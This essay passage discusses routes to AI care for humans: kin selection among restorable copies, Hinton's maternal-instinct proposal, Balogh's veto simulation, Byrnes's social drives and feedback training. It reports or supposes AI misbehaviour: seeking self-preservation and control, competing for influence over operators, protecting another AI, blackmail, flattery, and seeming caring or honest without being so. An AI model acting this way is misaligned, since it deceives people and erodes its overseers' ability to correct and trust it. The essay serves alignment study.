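and s cancels out. The same acts of help satisfy the rule as before, but the net gain shrinks to s × (rb − c). With s at 0.01, a rescue that would have been worth 2 is worth 0.02. Selection for rescuing copies becomes a hundred times weaker, and so does selection for fear of any accident that a restart can repair. What remains dangerous is the loss of every saved copy, or a decision by whoever holds the copies not to restore them. So a restorable agent might evolve little fear of accidents and still compete hard for hardware and for influence over its operators.

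Being able to restore an AI from a backup doesn't give kin selection a way to favor care for humans, since their relatedness to the AI, r, is still 0. But if an AI cared about humans for some other reason, restoration would let it lose less by acting on that care. An AI that already valued a person's life could send one of its copies into a burning building to save them and lose only an afternoon's memories.

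### Hinton's maternal instincts

Developers who want an AI to care about people could aim for that directly. The best-known proposal comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton argued that smart AI systems will soon try to stay alive and gain control, and that keeping them submissive will not work. He proposed giving them "maternal instincts" instead, because the only example he knows of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He said it was not clear to him how to do this technically. In a 2026 talk in Toronto, he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

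The proposal's main attraction is that an AI that cared for humans might protect that care. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports the argument Hinton made in Tenerife in October 2026. A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that could rewrite its own code would likewise judge each change by its current goals. The argument is good but rather alarming, because an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for people would protect that idea in the same way.

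Several critics dislike the model of mother and child itself. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li told CNN that it was the wrong framing and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, written by a mother of two, points out that the instinct gives way to exhaustion and that some mothers disguise domination as care. One reply was that nobody needs to build an AI that gets tired. That deals with exhaustion but makes domination more worrying, because a carer with poor judgment is harder to escape if it never tires.

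Other critics doubt the biology. Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, argues that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time, and that the idea of an automatic instinct owes much to stereotypes. This is a fair objection to the name, but it barely weakens the proposal. Rats can also come to care for pups through exposure alone, and a disposition that can be learned should be easier to give to a machine than one that depends on pregnancy. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, as TechCentral.ie reports, that human parental care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that machines could at best simulate caring, which guarantees nothing once incentives change. The agents in Cleanup suggest that a basic concern for others doesn't require hormones, but the worry about incentives is harder to answer.

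Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, addresses that worry in a very small simulated world. A "mother" network trains a "child" network and then leaves. People in this world get thirsty, and the child must choose between bringing each of them clean water within two steps and continuing its own task, which earns reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first.

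Balogh first proves that care will not arise by itself here. If neither the child's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the other person, relabelling which outcomes are harmful does not change how the child learns. Somebody has to put the other person's outcome into the training. Balogh does this by scoring that outcome 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a missed deadline and 0 for poisoning. The child learns to predict how acceptable each action is, taking into account the options the action leaves open for later. A veto then removes every action that scores below one-half, if a better one exists.

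The veto matters because it holds however large the reward for a task becomes, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a softer rule. For example, the program could instead multiply the value of each action by its grade. If helping was worth 3 with a grade of 1, and neglecting someone for a task had a grade of 0.2, the program would choose neglect once the task was worth more than 15. In a second world, where the child prepares a reply and then speaks it, networks with the full protection completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. Across 486 episodes they caused no avoidable harm.

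This proof of concept shows something narrower than care. The guarantees depend on a world with a fixed list of situations, 27 in the water world, and on designers who can say in advance what counts as harm. The child's values also don't change. It would still prefer its task to the thirsty person, but a rule stops it from acting on that preference. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the rule, which is the point Hinton was hopeful about.

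### Reverse-engineering human social drives

Byrnes wants to change the AI's preferences. He starts from a division of the brain that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls a remarkable synthesis of the field. A learning subsystem starts with almost no knowledge, like a network with random weights, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that train it. Evolution produced the steering subsystem in humans, and an engineer could write something similar for an AI without rerunning evolution.

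Two of the drives Byrnes identifies seem worth copying. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when people we admire think well of us, and over time it develops into pride in being, say, an honest person. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that sympathy alone would be disastrous. A powerful AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Hinton's critics had a milder form of this fear. In people, the drive for approval limits sympathy, because we take pride in respecting what others actually want. There should be a workable strength for sympathy, enough to matter without overriding everything else, but Byrnes does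 not know what it is.

Byrnes describes other ways this could go wrong. People don't feel sympathy for everyone who deserves it, and they feel it for some things that don't, such as teddy bears. Because another's suffering is unpleasant to think about, they also look away, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or is really doing fine. An AI might learn to do the same. Approval may keep people honest partly because they could get caught lying, but a superintelligence could devise lies with no such risk. Byrnes thinks that pride in one's own honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. An AI that learns from the approval of particular people will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because they react immediately to how it seems.

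For that reason Byrnes would rather build honesty on a dislike of being confused, which he believes is how he acquired his own. He tentatively recommends an AI that is more like a disagreeable, truth-seeking nerd than a mother, and that would help work out what to do next. The programme's strength is that Byrnes specifies mechanisms and examines where each would fail. But it assumes a future AI that learns as the brain does, and the neuroscience is still a hypothesis. Byrnes also has no model of human emotions detailed enough to build from, and says he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" instead of "super-doomed".

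### Learning care from people

Language models may already be acquiring some care by a third route, which requires neither relatives nor death. They learn from the writing of people who love adopted children, rescue strangers and look after animals, so a model can pick up care for non-relatives without first evolving care for kin. Developers then collect people's judgments of the model's answers and train it to give the kind those people prefer.

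The behaviour of current models offers some support. Models that protected a threatened AI colleague protected a human employee about as much, which is better for us than kin selection would predict. Feedback also partly meets the condition in Balogh's proof, because the model learns in part from people's reactions. Developers can already test the result in models that millions of people use, whereas Hinton's proposal has no established method and Byrnes's is for a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

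However, feedback records what people think of an answer, which can differ from how the answer affects them. Many users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Byrnes's point about honesty also applies to care, in that training on approval can teach a model to seem caring, which looks the same as being caring for as long as people can check. Whatever in human writing teaches a model tenderness can evidently teach it harmful behaviour too. A press release from the company Zenodelic.ai, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026), summarises an April 2026 Anthropic paper on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to that summary, patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions had emerged in the model without anyone designing them, and they helped to cause blackmail and flattery.

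Some writers think the remedy is to give AI a proper upbringing. Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, recommends studying the parents, grandparents and teachers who raise human children. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) proposes controlling a new AI strictly, then gradually loosening control as it matures, with people and the AI eventually negotiating its goals. The weakness of the comparison is that children are born with drives that make a parent's feelings matter to them, and good parenting shapes those drives but doesn't create them. A language model starts with habits learned from text, which may or may not serve the same purpose. If they don't, loosening control as a parent does would be a serious mistake, because a model that had only learned to seem caring would still appear to mature normally.
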